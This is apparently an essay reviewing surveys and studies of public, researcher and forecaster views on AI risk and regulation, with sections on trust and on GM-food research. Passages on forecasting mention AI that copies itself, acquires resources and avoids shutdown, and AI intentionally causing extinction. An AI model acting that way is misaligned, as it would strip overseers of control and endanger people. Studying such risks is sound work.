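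The policy being asked about probably matters most. Nearly everyone can agree to "regulation" or "legal requirements", including people who love AI and just want it to work properly. Bans appeal mainly to people who expect serious harm. The AI Policy Institute's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026) describes a June 2026 poll of 1,007 likely American voters, most of whom favoured measures to make AI use safe over either an outright ban or no rules. These voters would count as supporters in Lundgren and Tallberg's survey but might count as opponents in Bullock's.

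Asking questions in similar wording can also exaggerate the link between perceived risk and support for regulation. In the AIMS survey, people used the same scale to agree or disagree that AI will cause harm and that governments should ban some of it. Anyone who tends to agree with statements will appear both to fear AI and to support bans. Bullock and colleagues add that the many questions about risk and safety may have steered people's answers.

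Answers to questions about trust are just as sensitive to wording. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly collection of data on AI, cites two surveys from 2025 on whether Americans trust their government to regulate AI. The polling company Ipsos found that 31% trusted it to do so "responsibly", while Pew found that 44% trusted it to do so "effectively". Other differences between the surveys may have contributed to the gap, but "responsibly" also tends to make people think of the government's motives, and "effectively" of its competence.

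Another survey in the same collection, by Ipsos and Google, appears to contradict the preference for safety. Worldwide, 58% of people said it was more important to advance science, medicine and other fields through AI innovation, while 41% said it was more important to protect industries through regulation. But protecting industries is a much less attractive purpose than protecting people from harm. The wording also changes which countries look cautious. India was one of the few countries that preferred regulation in the Ipsos and Google survey, but it had one of the weakest preferences for safety in Lundgren and Tallberg's, at 3 points, compared with 22 in the United Kingdom.

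Countries differ for other reasons too. China had the highest average support for regulation of the seven countries but the weakest preference for safety, at 1 point, which is too small to distinguish from zero. Lundgren and Tallberg combined all seven countries when they tested what predicts support, which could have hidden a link between trust and support in the United States. American trust had also changed by the time of their survey. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) shows that Democrats have since become more doubtful than Republicans about the government's ability to regulate AI.

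The studies differ on how much political views matter. Ideology made little difference in Lundgren and Tallberg's survey, but in Germany 94% of left-wing voters wanted legal requirements, compared with 88% of right-wing voters and 84% of everyone else, including non-voters. In America, Bullock and colleagues found that conservatives were somewhat more likely to support bans, but not after adjusting for perceived risk. These gaps are small by the standards of modern politics. Boffa, Levi and colleagues (2026), who studied 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy, also start from the premise that AI has not yet become a strongly polarising issue in advanced democracies. They found that people knew little about AI and were widely pessimistic about its effect on jobs. Ideology is less likely to predict people's views on an issue when the parties have not taken firm sides, and this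 could change if the Sanders-Casar bill or a similar one becomes a test of party loyalty.

### Perceived risk is not a technical belief

Even the strongest link between perceived risk and support for regulation would not show that people's positions follow from what they think AI will be able to do. People who call AI a risk to society may be thinking less about its abilities than about the companies that own it or the officials they don't trust to control it. The AIMS question on extinction comes closer to measuring a technical belief, but people could expect extinction because they think AI will be uncontrollable or because they think its owners will be careless. So most surveys on AI regulation do not directly test whether people's positions depend on their technical beliefs.

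Comparing the public with AI experts shows the difference between perceived risk and beliefs about capabilities. Stanford HAI reports that when the two groups disagree about future capabilities, the public expects slower progress than the experts 71% of the time. Ordinary Americans expect AI to assist with 10% of working hours by 2030, while experts expect 18%. Yet in a separate Pew survey, 64% of American adults expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, compared with 39% of experts. Because the public expects less progress than experts but more harm, a researcher who used perceived risk as a proxy for beliefs about capabilities would rank the two groups in the wrong order.

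Findings about people's knowledge of AI suggest something similar. *When Will AI Transform Society?* (2025), a Swedish survey, found that people who knew more about AI tended to expect various advanced capabilities to arrive later. In Lundgren and Tallberg's survey, people who knew more about AI were more supportive of regulation. If both patterns held among the same people, some of the strongest supporters of regulation would expect slower progress, and would presumably want regulation for other reasons, such as harms that AI already causes. But this is only a possibility, because the two surveys covered different countries and measured knowledge differently.

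An experiment by the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested the effect of a technical belief more directly. In March 2024 they surveyed 2,440 American adults. According to ScienceBlog, some read a forecast that AI would reach human level by 2026, others read forecasts of 2030 or 2060, and a control group read no forecast. UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* reports that the forecasts with earlier dates made people slightly more anxious about losing their jobs to automation. They did not meaningfully change support for retraining workers or for a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone.

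The forecasts also barely changed people's estimates of when job losses would happen, so this result does not show that technical beliefs have little influence on policy. People may not have believed the forecasts, or may not have thought the forecasts applied to them. If so, the experiment shows that reading a forecast on a screen does little to persuade people, but not what they would want if they really expected human-level AI within two years. Retraining and basic income are also very different from a ban on superintelligence. Someone may oppose a basic income because she thinks it would discourage work, whatever she expects of AI.

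The AIMS surveys contain some of the questions that a better test would need. *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* reports that they also asked when artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what humans can) will arrive, and that people expect it within five years. Bullock and colleagues did not include such dates in their models. Adding them, for people who answered both sets of questions, would show whether support for a ban differs between two Americans who trust the government and the companies equally, if one expects general AI in 2028 and the other in 2060. The survey would still need to ask what people think such an AI could do, because one person may expect a better office assistant soon while another expects, much later, something that nobody can switch off.

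## Whether trust comes before or after the judgement of a technology

Bullock and colleagues could not tell whether distrust of AI companies causes fear of AI or results from it. Psychologists who studied GM food had the same problem more than twenty years ago and proposed two rival explanations.

Siegrist (2000) argued in *The Influence of Trust and Perceptions of Risks and Benefits* that trust comes before the judgement of a technology. In this account, people who trust the institutions that use gene technology see more benefit and less risk in it, and accept it for that reason. In the other account, associated with the psychologist Richard Eiser, a general feeling about the technology produces both the trust and the judgements of risk and benefit.

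The difference matters to anyone designing a regulator. If Siegrist's account is right, a regulator that earns trust will also make people less afraid of the technology, whereas if Eiser's is right, people will go on distrusting the regulator until they like the technology better.

### What surveys on GM food can show

Poortinga and Pidgeon (2005), in *Trust in Risk Regulation*, compared the accounts using three sets of data on British opinions of GM food. Their results supported Eiser's account. People's trust in regulation seemed to reflect how acceptable they found GM food rather than determine it. A general good or bad feeling about GM food accounted for much of the overlap between trust, acceptability, perceived risk and perceived benefit.

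A survey taken at one moment can test the accounts because they predict different correlations. Suppose, with invented numbers, that acceptance of GM food correlates at 0.6 with trust and −0.7 with perceived risk. If acceptance stands for a general feeling that shapes the other two answers, trust and perceived risk should correlate at 0.6 × −0.7, or −0.42. If trust affects acceptance only by lowering perceived risk, that correlation has to be much stronger, about −0.86, because −0.86 × −0.7 gives about 0.6.

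A result of −0.42 would therefore count against the simple chain from trust to risk to acceptance, but it would not show that trust comes last. Trust might shape a person's overall opinion of GM food, and that opinion might then influence her answer about risk, which would produce the same correlations. Results that support Siegrist's chain have the same weakness, as did the figures on trust in companies in Bullock's survey.

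### An experiment with beer and yoghurt

Frewer, Scholderer and Bredahl (2003), in *Communicating about the Risks and Benefits of Genetically Modified Foods*, varied the source of information at random rather than relying only on correlations. Scholderer (2004), in *Consumer Attitudes towards Genetically Modified Foods in Europe*, reports that in June and July 1999, interviewers in shopping malls in Denmark, Germany, Italy and the United Kingdom recruited 1,405 people who regularly drank beer or ate yoghurt. Each person first rated the use of gene technology in food on three scales, one of which ran from "extremely bad" to "extremely good".

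The shoppers then looked at four beers or four yoghurts, one of them supposedly made with genetically modified yeast or bacteria. Most also received a brochure with the arguments on both sides of the GM debate or a leaflet about the modified product. The researchers randomly attributed this material to the European Commission, a fictional industry association or a fictional consumer association. Finally, the shoppers rated the risks and benefits of GM food and said how expert and trustworthy they found the source.

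The material hardly changed anyone's view of GM food, whichever source it was attributed to. Scholderer estimates that people's earlier views explained 7% of the differences in how they rated the source's expertise and 10% of the differences in how they rated its trustworthiness, while the identity of the source explained 4% and 6%. Frewer and colleagues conclude that attitudes drove trust in the source rather than the reverse.

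People gave their views before they saw the source, so their rating of it cannot have caused those views. This is an advantage over a survey. However, Scholderer overstates the effect by calling it "enormously high", since even his 10% leaves 90% of the differences unexplained. His figures for individual countries are also weaker than his averages. Earlier views mattered more than the source in only four of the eight comparisons, and the source mattered slightly more in two. But the interviewers had turned away anyone who gave the lowest possible answer on all three scales, and including these strong opponents would probably have made earlier views look more important.

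The experiment is weaker evidence on whether trust can change attitudes. Because the leaflet persuaded nobody, we can't tell whether it would have persuaded more people if it had come from a more trusted source. Two of the three sources also had no record, so people had little to judge them by except the name and the text. The experiment didn't assign shoppers their earlier views, so it can't show where those views came from. A British shopper who disliked GM food in 1999 may have done so because of how the authorities had handled BSE. In that case, distrust of the authorities led to the dislike of GM food, which came before the distrust of the leaflet's author.

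### An American study that found a larger effect of trust

James (2002), in *The Effect of Trust on Public Support for Biotechnology*, drew the opposite conclusion from telephone interviews with 1,067 Americans between November 1997 and February 1998. He counted people as trusting if they had at least some confidence in both university scientists and food manufacturers, and as supporters if they considered biotechnology in food production useful, morally acceptable and worth encouraging. About half the sample met each definition.

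Among otherwise similar people, those who trusted were about 15 percentage points more likely to be supporters. James thought this figure was biased because it took trust as given, when people decide whom to trust partly by weighing what they could gain or lose. After he allowed for the causes of trust, its estimated effect rose to 66 points. For genetically modified crops, it rose from 10 points to between 45 and 51.

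One of James's two methods uses instrumental variables. An instrument changes how much people trust and can affect their support only through that trust. For example, a coin toss could decide who hears a convincing apology from a food company, and any difference in support between the two groups would then have to come from trust. James had no such randomization and instead used people's own answers about whether biotechnology was risky, whether they expected to benefit from it personally and whether current regulations were sufficient.

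The answer about personal benefit is a poor instrument. Someone who expects to benefit from biotechnology has a reason to support it even if she trusts nobody, but James's method counts that support as an effect of trust. In his data, expecting a benefit made people 22 points more likely to trust. Suppose it also made them 11 points more likely to support biotechnology for reasons unrelated to trust. If this were the only instrument, the method would overstate the effect of trust by 11/0.22, or 50 points, which is nearly the whole difference between 15 and 66. A direct effect of 11 points is quite plausible, because in the same models, believing that biotechnology would improve life generally raised support by 10 to 13 points.

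James also concedes part of Eiser's case. In his model, perceived risk lowers trust by 11 points, so the judgement of the technology comes first. He ends by asking whether perceived risks and benefits need the same treatment as trust, and they surely do.

A smaller result in the study is harder to explain as a single general feeling about biotechnology. College graduates were 7 percentage points less likely than similar people to trust the scientists and manufacturers, but about 11 points more likely to support biotechnology in food. If both answers only reflected how much someone liked biotechnology, education should have moved them in the same direction.

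In *Trust and Risk Perception*, a review of the field, Siegrist (2021) is more cautious than he was in 2000. He concludes that the importance of trust depends on the hazard and on whom researchers ask, and that most of the evidence comes from surveys, which show little about causes. He calls for more experiments to test whether trust influences people's attitudes to a technology or results from them.

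### The change of government in 2025

Researchers cannot randomly assign people's trust in the national government, but an election can change it for reasons that have little to do with AI. When Donald Trump succeeded Joe Biden in January 2025, different officials took charge of regulating the same technology. Surveys from the Pew Research Center show how opinions in each party changed. The newest figures on trust come from *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), which reports a survey of 5,119 adults in February 2026, and those on concern come from *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (Anderson and Bishop, 2025). The figures for each party include independents who lean towards it.

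| Share of each party | Years | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively | 2024, 2026 | 54% → 74% | 70% → 61% |
| Little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 2024, 2026 | 59% → 65% | 60% → 53% |
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 2023, 2025 | 46% → 51% | 59% → 50% |

The reversal in trust in government came quickly. Anderson and Bishop report that by March 2025, two months after the inauguration, 54% of Republicans but only 36% of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively. Polls for Fox News show the same reversal. In the 2023 poll described by Kasperowicz in *Regulate AI?*, Republicans were far more doubtful than Democrats that the government could regulate AI properly. By June 2025, 52% of Republicans and 30% of Democrats were confident that it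 could, according to Fox News' *Lawmakers debate AI regulation in Trump's spending bill* (2025). The change barely shows in the national totals. Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence* puts the share without confidence at 63% and describes it as largely consistent since 2023.

A general feeling about AI cannot explain why the parties changed places. Nothing that happened in AI during those months is likely to have made Democrats trust the regulator less and Republicans trust it more. In the March survey, 54% of Democrats also trusted the European Union to regulate AI effectively, many more than trusted their own country to regulate the same technology. So this kind of trust depends on more than people's opinion of AI, and may well reflect their opinion of the president.

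Distrust of companies, by contrast, moved by 6 or 7 points in each party, in the same direction as concern about AI and by a roughly similar amount. Eiser's account predicts this, but trust could also have come first, with Republicans becoming less concerned about AI because they trusted the companies more.

### Whether demand for regulation followed

If people want regulation because they trust the government to do it well, Democrats should have wanted less of it after January 2025 and Republicans more. Several polls help test this. The 2023 poll in Kasperowicz's report asked how important federal regulation of AI was. Cobb County Courier's *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue* describes a university survey from April 2025 on strict regulation. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* (2026) reports a survey from February and March 2026.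 Star-Telegram's *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?* covers an AI Policy Institute poll from the same year, and Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) has figures from October. The wording differs between polls, so the useful number is the gap between the parties within each one.

| Poll | Position | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
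|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kasperowicz, 2023 | Federal regulation is very or somewhat important | 82% | 71% | 11 |
| Cobb County Courier, April 2025 | Supports strict regulation | 66% | 54% | 12 |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, early 2026 | The government has done too little | 77% | 53% | 24 |
| Star-Telegram, 2026 | Supports a formal review of the most advanced models before release | 76% | 64% | 12 |
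| Navigator Research, October 2026 | Wants more regulation | 74% | 61% | 13 |

Demand does not seem to have followed trust in government. In 2024 Republicans were 16 points more likely than Democrats to lack confidence in the government, and by 2026 they were 13 points less likely, a swing of 29 points. If a third of that swing had carried over to demand, the Democrats' 11-point lead would have almost disappeared, but it is 12 or 13 points in three of the four later polls. It is 24 points in the fourth, which used the only question about what the government has already done. That question invites Democrats to criticise a Republican administration and Republicans to defend it.

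Concern about AI and distrust of companies do not explain the lead much better. In 2023 Republicans were the more worried party, and in 2024 the two parties distrusted companies equally, yet Democrats were already keener on regulation. A lead that survives all these changes looks more like an old disagreement about whether government should regulate business at all, which Kahan would count among people's values. (The university survey found that party made no significant difference once it took account of ideology and personal characteristics.)

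But changes in trust could have affected demand for regulation in opposite ways and cancelled out. Among Democrats, falling confidence in the government may have reduced support for regulation while growing distrust of the companies increased it, and the reverse may have happened among Republicans. Bullock and colleagues found that support for regulation rises with trust in government and falls with trust in companies, which would produce this result.

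A comparison of two surveys suggests that trust in government matters. Governing (2023) cites an August 2023 Pew survey in which 39% of Republicans and a quarter of Democrats thought regulation of AI would go too far. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Topline* (2026) shows that in early 2026 only 7% of Republicans and 9% of Democrats said the government had done too much. Republicans may worry less about overregulation when their own party is in charge. But the first question was about future regulation and the second was about what the government had already done, and someone who thinks it has not done too much so far can still fear future rules.

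### Rising demand across the country

Two repeated polls that kept the same question wording show that demand for AI regulation has grown among Americans as a whole. Navigator's figure rose six points to 66% between December 2025 and October 2026. The share who say the government is not doing enough to regulate AI rose from 69% in April 2025 to 74% in March 2026, according to Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

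The same Quinnipiac polls found a larger rise in perceived harm. The share expecting AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44% to 55%, and the share expecting it to reduce the number of jobs rose from 56% to 70%. Distrust of companies was 59% in both of Pew's surveys, and confidence in the government fell slightly. The national trend therefore fits an explanation based on perceived risk better than one based on either kind of trust. These are only a handful of polls, though. The later Quinnipiac poll had a margin of error of 3.3 points, and if the earlier one was equally precise, a rise of five points is barely more than chance could produce.

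Annenberg's survey also links demand for government action to expected harm. Of the people who expected AI's effect on the country to be very negative, 83% said the government had done too little, compared with 43% of those who expected it to be very positive. The second group was only 7% of the sample, fewer than a hundred people, so the 43% could be off by ten points. Because the survey was taken at one moment, it can't show which opinion came first.

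### Wanting rules from a government one doubts

Many people evidently want more regulation from a government they do not expect to regulate well. In 2026, 74% of Democrats lacked confidence in the government on AI and 74% wanted more regulation. If opinions changed little between February and October, at least 48% of Democrats held both views, because the two shares add up to 148%. The minimum for Republicans is 22%.

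People can have little confidence in the government to regulate effectively and still want more regulation. A Democrat who thinks Trump's officials will leave the companies alone may report no confidence in them and want more regulation for the same reason. In her case, the lack of rules causes the distrust, and lower trust goes with higher demand for regulation. A Republican who fears clumsy officials might also report low confidence but want fewer rules. Both would count as distrustful in Pew's question, which by itself could hide a link between trust and demand for regulation.

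People may also have another regulator in mind. When Navigator Research asked Americans to pick the three entities they most trusted to regulate AI, 48% chose independent experts outside government and the industry, and 33% chose a new federal agency for AI. AI companies and an international organisation got 21% each. Neither party looks like an obvious alternative to the current administration, since 39% of adults in September 2026 trusted neither to do a good job on AI (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*).

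### The limits of comparing separate samples

Sampling error is the smallest of the problems. Pew's surveys include more than 2,000 people in each party group, so if the 2024 survey was about as large, chance alone could move the figures by three or four points between surveys. Trust in government changed by far more than that, and the changes in trust in companies probably aren't due to chance either.

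A more serious difficulty is that the polls show only net changes. The Democrats who lost confidence in the government may not be the ones who changed their minds about regulation. Suppose that 20 in every 100 Democrats lost confidence and half of them stopped wanting more regulation as a result, while ten others started wanting it because an AI system had cost them work. The polls would show no change in demand for regulation, even though losing confidence had a strong effect on those who lost it.

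People also change parties. If a voter came to like Trump and began to lean Republican, both parties' average views on AI would shift even if nobody had changed their mind. The meaning of "more regulation" also depends on the existing rules. If the government drops some rules, a person who wants the same ones as before will start to say she wants more regulation.

Comparing the parties removes the influence of events that affected both equally, such as the spread of chatbots, which about half of adults now use, but not of other changes that came with the new president. Besides changing how far each party's voters trusted the regulator, his election changed which AI policies they heard their leaders defend, and perhaps how they saw the technology companies. The election is therefore a better instrument than James's answers about personal benefit, but not equivalent to random assignment.

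Pew could get closer to an answer by tracking people it already surveys. Its respondents belong to a panel that it surveys regularly, so some of those who answered in 2026 probably also answered in 2024. If Pew also asked them each time how much regulation they wanted, it could compare Democrats who lost confidence in the government with Democrats who never had any. Both groups would have lived through the same two years of AI news, so if trust in government drives demand for regulation, only the first group should now want less of it.

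## Whether experts and forecasters argue from technical belief

Most people in these polls have to rely on others to tell them what AI can do. People who study AI or forecast for a living can judge more of the evidence themselves, so their views should be the most likely to follow from technical beliefs. Yet they disagree greatly about how dangerous AI is, and researchers have tried to find out why by having them debate each other.

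### Eight weeks of argument about catastrophe

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies prediction, ran a tournament on threats to humanity. It brought together specialists and "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting world events. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that the specialists were more pessimistic, especially about AI. Neither side changed its views much during four months of discussion, although the organisers rewarded people for sharing their best arguments.

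Some readers suspected that the two sides had not really engaged with each other. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues tested this in a follow-up in April and May 2023, described in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. They recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people concerned about AI, mostly safety researchers. Over eight weeks the participants debated online and held moderated video calls in pairs, in which each had to summarise the other's view. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

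Participants estimated the chance that AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned participants' median fell from 25% to 20%. By the end, each side could list the other's best arguments fairly accurately, so misunderstanding probably wasn't the main reason for the remaining gap.

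Such stubbornness is not unique to AI. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports that, among surveyed scholars who had worked with their opponents, about 34% said someone's beliefs had shifted, 24% said no one's had, and 41% gave a more complicated answer.

Six of the concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them. Three of the six said they did so because governments and the public were beginning to take AI risk seriously after OpenAI released GPT-4. One of them went from 60% to 30%, partly because slowing or stopping AI research now looked more feasible. The experts' biggest disagreement about AI therefore isn't purely technical, since a forecast of catastrophe includes a guess about how institutions will respond.

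### Agreement about capabilities, disagreement about harm

The two groups nearly agreed on one question about capabilities. The median sceptic put the chance of "powerful AI" by 2100 at 90%, and the median concerned participant put it at 88%. Rosenberg and colleagues defined powerful AI as a system that outperforms humans at thinking in more than 95% of economically relevant fields.

Dividing each group's final forecast of catastrophe by its forecast of powerful AI gives an estimate of how dangerous the group thinks such AI would be. The estimate is rough because the medians may come from different people. It is about 23% for the concerned group and 0.13% for the sceptics, a ratio of about 170 to 1. By this measure, nearly all of the disagreement is about what happens after powerful AI arrives.

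But powerful AI in this sense may not be enough for a catastrophe. Sceptics expected that a long tail of important tasks would still need people, and that physical skills would lag behind mental ones. Although the two groups agreed about powerful AI, they disagreed about when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future. The median concerned participant answered 2045 and the median sceptic 2450.

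Rosenberg and colleagues identify four main sources of disagreement.

- How long it will take AI to far surpass humans in every relevant field.
- How often AI systems will develop goals that could lead to human extinction.
- Whether killing everybody will remain difficult, even for an advanced AI.
- How well society will respond to the danger.

The first three are mostly technical and the fourth is mostly about institutions. The study did not measure how much each contributes, but its forecasts of particular outcomes by 2100 give some indication.

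| Outcome by 2100 | Concerned median | Sceptic median |
|---|---|---|
| AI intentionally causes human extinction | 12% | 0.02% |
| AI causes human extinction unintentionally | 3% | 0.01% |
| People use AI to cause human extinction | 0.5% | 0.03% |
| Misuse of AI by people causes a large drop in well-being | 2% | 4% |
| Powerful AI exists but is not widely used | 4% | 20.4% |

The groups were furthest apart on what AI might do by itself. Their estimates of extinction risk differed by a factor of 600 for an AI that kills everyone on purpose and about 17 for human misuse of AI. The sceptics were slightly more pessimistic than the concerned group about people misusing AI to make life much worse. If the sceptics simply had more faith in the people and institutions that would control AI, they should have been less worried about this kind of misuse too.

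The last row could reflect more faith in institutions, because powerful AI might go unused if people jointly decide not to use it. It could equally reflect a belief that the technology will be too expensive, another reason listed in the question.

### What the participants said about institutions

Some of the sceptics did trust governments to react. One participant, Kim (all names are aliases), had become more confident that governments would regulate AI, because "they are paying attention, and they do care." Another, James, compared humanity to an immune system that would respond once AI did something bad, and expected people to use some AI systems to hunt for others that had gone wrong.

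Concerned participants had less faith in both governments and companies. Riley thought governments had handled nuclear weapons and climate change badly, and that "regulation usually happens years after the first problems arise." Teshi called the leading AI laboratories reckless and complained that they neglected straightforward precautions. Riley also argued that even a company that isn't unusually careless may accept a small chance of causing a catastrophe for a much larger chance of getting rich, since it would keep the profits while everyone shared the risk.

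These remarks sound like the institutional view of GM crops applied to AI, and Riley appeals to how institutions handled earlier dangers, as PABE's focus groups did. But the participants' forecasts about regulation do not follow the same pattern. The median concerned participant thought it 80% likely that by 2030 the US government would require AI systems to be tested before deployment, while the median sceptic thought it 10% likely. The concerned group also thought a well-funded international body on AI safety that included the United States and China was more likely, at 25% against the sceptics' 15%. The sceptics gave the higher figure on a broader question about AI regulation, but only by 50% to 36%.

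So the sceptics' low forecasts of catastrophe did not generally rest on expecting governments to pass more rules. They may have thought that governments would act if AI became dangerous, but that it would not become dangerous by 2030.

On the broader question, the concerned participants' median forecast of catastrophe was 18% if the regulation passed and about 28% if it did not. The sceptics' medians were 0.10% and 0.14%. Both groups' medians were roughly a third lower if the regulation passed, but even then the concerned group's was 180 times the sceptics'.

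These figures do not measure how well participants thought the regulation would work. A strict law might reduce the danger, but its passage would also suggest that AI had become alarming enough to make politicians act. Most participants seem to have considered such signals, which could be why a law on testing did not change either group's median. Participants may also misjudge their own reactions. Concerned participants often said particular policies would hardly change their forecasts, yet a few of them lowered their forecasts substantially when politicians started paying attention.

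One recorded conversation shows that a person can doubt institutions and still think catastrophe very unlikely. Blake, a sceptic who put the chance of catastrophe at 0.2%, did not think present safeguards looked sufficient and did not know whether anyone would invent better ones in time. Blake expected the result to be "haphazard and partially effective." Wesley, a concerned participant, could not see how such a low forecast followed. The moderator suggested that Blake was leaving room for countless possibilities nobody had thought of, and Blake accepted that this might be fair. Wesley replied that unforeseen outcomes need not be good. They disagreed about how to reason about an unprecedented event, and a better regulator would not have resolved that disagreement.

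Rosenberg and colleagues found this kind of dispute throughout the project. The two sides started from different observations. Sceptics, who distrusted long chains of theoretical argument, noted that the world usually changes slowly, while concerned participants noted that the arrival of a more intelligent species, such as humans, has often wiped out less intelligent ones. These starting points affect how much a technical argument can change a person's mind, but they are neither technical beliefs about AI nor opinions of any institution.

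### Whose change of mind would count

Trust mattered more clearly when the participants forecast how various events by 2030 would change their estimates. In each group, the most informative event was a change of mind among people like themselves.

The median sceptic would put the chance of catastrophe at 1%, about ten times as high as before, if the median superforecaster's estimate of the chance of extinction from AI rose to at least 5%. The median forecast among concerned participants would fall to 6% if at least three of five named alignment researchers, who study how to make AI do what people intend, said that their own estimates had halved. If that didn't happen, it would rise to about 32%.

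The same announcement from the alignment researchers would not change the median sceptic's estimate. Gus, one of the sceptics, explained, "They seem to think very differently to me." Concerned participants were more willing to learn from the other side. Their estimate would be 28% if the superforecasters became worried and about 17% if they did not.

This is source trust, since the participants were deciding whose judgement to treat as evidence. They probably expected people whose reasoning they trusted to change their minds only after learning something important. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is more likely than social pressure from friends, although their study could not separate the two. The sceptics complained mainly about the other side's reasoning rather than its honesty. For instance, they said its members spent too much time among people who agreed with them.

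A technical demonstration could still influence both groups. If METR or a similar organisation found that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown in the real world, the median sceptic's forecast would rise tenfold to 1%. However, sceptics thought such a finding only 1% likely. Whether it would happen was one of the best questions the participants found, yet the answer would on average close only about 5% of the gap between a typical pair. This also assumes that both sides would believe METR.

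The study measured forecasts of catastrophe, not support for particular laws, which is its greatest limitation here. A sceptic and a concerned participant could want the same law. Gus, a sceptic, said, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk." Another sceptic thought the policy response should be the same whether a disaster that killed 60% of humanity had a 1% or a 25% chance, because both figures were "too damn high". With a loss that large, the formula can justify a rule at either probability. The study also had only 22 participants, chosen because they disagreed strongly, so it cannot show how common their reasons are among experts.

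### How accurate the forecasters have been

A source's track record might be a better reason for the two sides to trust it than a shared way of thinking. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares forecasts from the 2022 tournament with what happened on the 38 of its 172 questions whose answers are now known.

Both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more so than specialists. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance of this happening by then, and specialists 8.6%. Across this and three other measures of progress, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7% and specialists 24.6%.

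On all the questions together, however, superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate. Both groups were too optimistic about green technology, and individuals in neither group beat a simple rule that assumed nothing would change. More importantly, accuracy barely correlated with how much long-term risk people expected from AI or anything else, so the results so far are little help in choosing which expert to trust about 2100.

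Learning that they had underestimated the speed of AI progress need not have made the sceptics much more worried about catastrophe either. They already thought powerful AI was very likely by 2100. Faster progress is a reason for them to think AI might displace humans sooner, but it does little to change their doubts about its goals and its ability to kill everyone.

More evidence is coming from a panel that the institute set up in 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes monthly surveys of experts, superforecasters and the public about what AI will be able to do, how widely people will use it and what effects it will have. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* covers a round on whether AI could set off an explosion of capabilities by improving itself. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update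 Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers a later round that repeated a question from the summer of 2025. Repeated forecasts can show whether people respond to new technical evidence. If the institute also recorded which institutions the panellists trusted and which laws they supported, it could test whether changing a forecast leads people to change their position on regulation.

### What AI researchers worry about

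People who volunteer to forecast human extinction may not be typical of those who build and study AI. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues surveyed a much broader group in June and July 2024 for *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026). They invited 99,516 people who had recently written papers on AI and analysed 4,260 responses. The response rate was 7.6%, so the results may over-represent researchers interested in such questions.

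The researchers were much more positive about AI than the public. Of those surveyed, 87% thought its benefits outweighed or balanced its risks, compared with 57% in an earlier survey of the British public. Another 9% thought the risks were greater, compared with 28% of the public. The two groups largely agreed about the harms, and both put disinformation, the use of data without consent and cybercrime at the top of the list.

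O'Donovan and colleagues also asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and sorted the answers into about 50 categories. The most common were malicious use (11%), misuse (10%), misinformation (9%) and the effect on jobs (7%). Only 3% named existential risk, but others may also take it seriously, because someone who thinks extinction has a 5% chance may still worry most about something that is already happening.

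The survey did not directly ask researchers whom they trusted, but some of their worries were about institutions. Concentration of power, the pursuit of profit and the behaviour of technology companies together account for at most 9% of answers. Existential risk, advanced AI and problems of alignment and control together also account for at most 9%. Both shares may be lower, because an answer could fall into more than one category. On this crude count, AI researchers were about as likely to be worried mainly by companies as by AI escaping human control.

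Many more expressed doubts about companies when asked about them in the survey. A majority thought the technology industry had too much influence over the priorities of AI research. Two thirds agreed that people who create AI systems should be responsible for the effects, and only a quarter would let companies train models on any publicly available text or images.

Working for a company made little difference to that last opinion. Among university researchers, 47% wanted companies to get explicit permission from the creators, compared with 43% of those in industry. But industry researchers were more likely to say that the public worries too much about AI. This could be because of loyalty to their employers, what they know about the products, or the kind of person who chooses to work in industry.

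In the same survey, about half of respondents agreed that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is inevitable and a quarter disagreed. Their answers are fairly close to technical beliefs, although the survey didn't define AGI. Existential risk or alignment was the main worry for 5% of those who agreed and 1% of those who disagreed, while hype was the main worry for 2% and 10%. So beliefs about capabilities seem to affect what researchers worry about.

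Yet researchers who thought AGI inevitable were also much more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible. People who believe a powerful technology is coming may want to slow it down or to build it first, depending on what they expect it to do and who they think will control it. The belief might also follow from enthusiasm, since someone who is excited about AGI has a reason to call it inevitable.

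O'Donovan and colleagues also discuss two surveys that compare experts with the public. One, by Bao and colleagues, found that 41% of AI scientists saw both high risks and high benefits in AI, about twice the share among the public. A survey question that makes people choose between risk and opportunity would misrepresent these scientists' views. In the other, the Pew Research Center found that 1,013 AI experts were more optimistic than the public but, like the public, wanted more regulation.

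### Politics among nanoscientists

In *Of Risks and Regulations*, Corley, Scheufele and Hu (2009) used a survey of 363 leading American nanotechnology researchers to examine whether experts' positions on regulation depend on more than the risks they see. Scientists who saw more risk in nanotechnology were more supportive of regulating it, but economic conservatives were less supportive than liberals even after accounting for the risk they saw. The benefits scientists expected made no significant difference.

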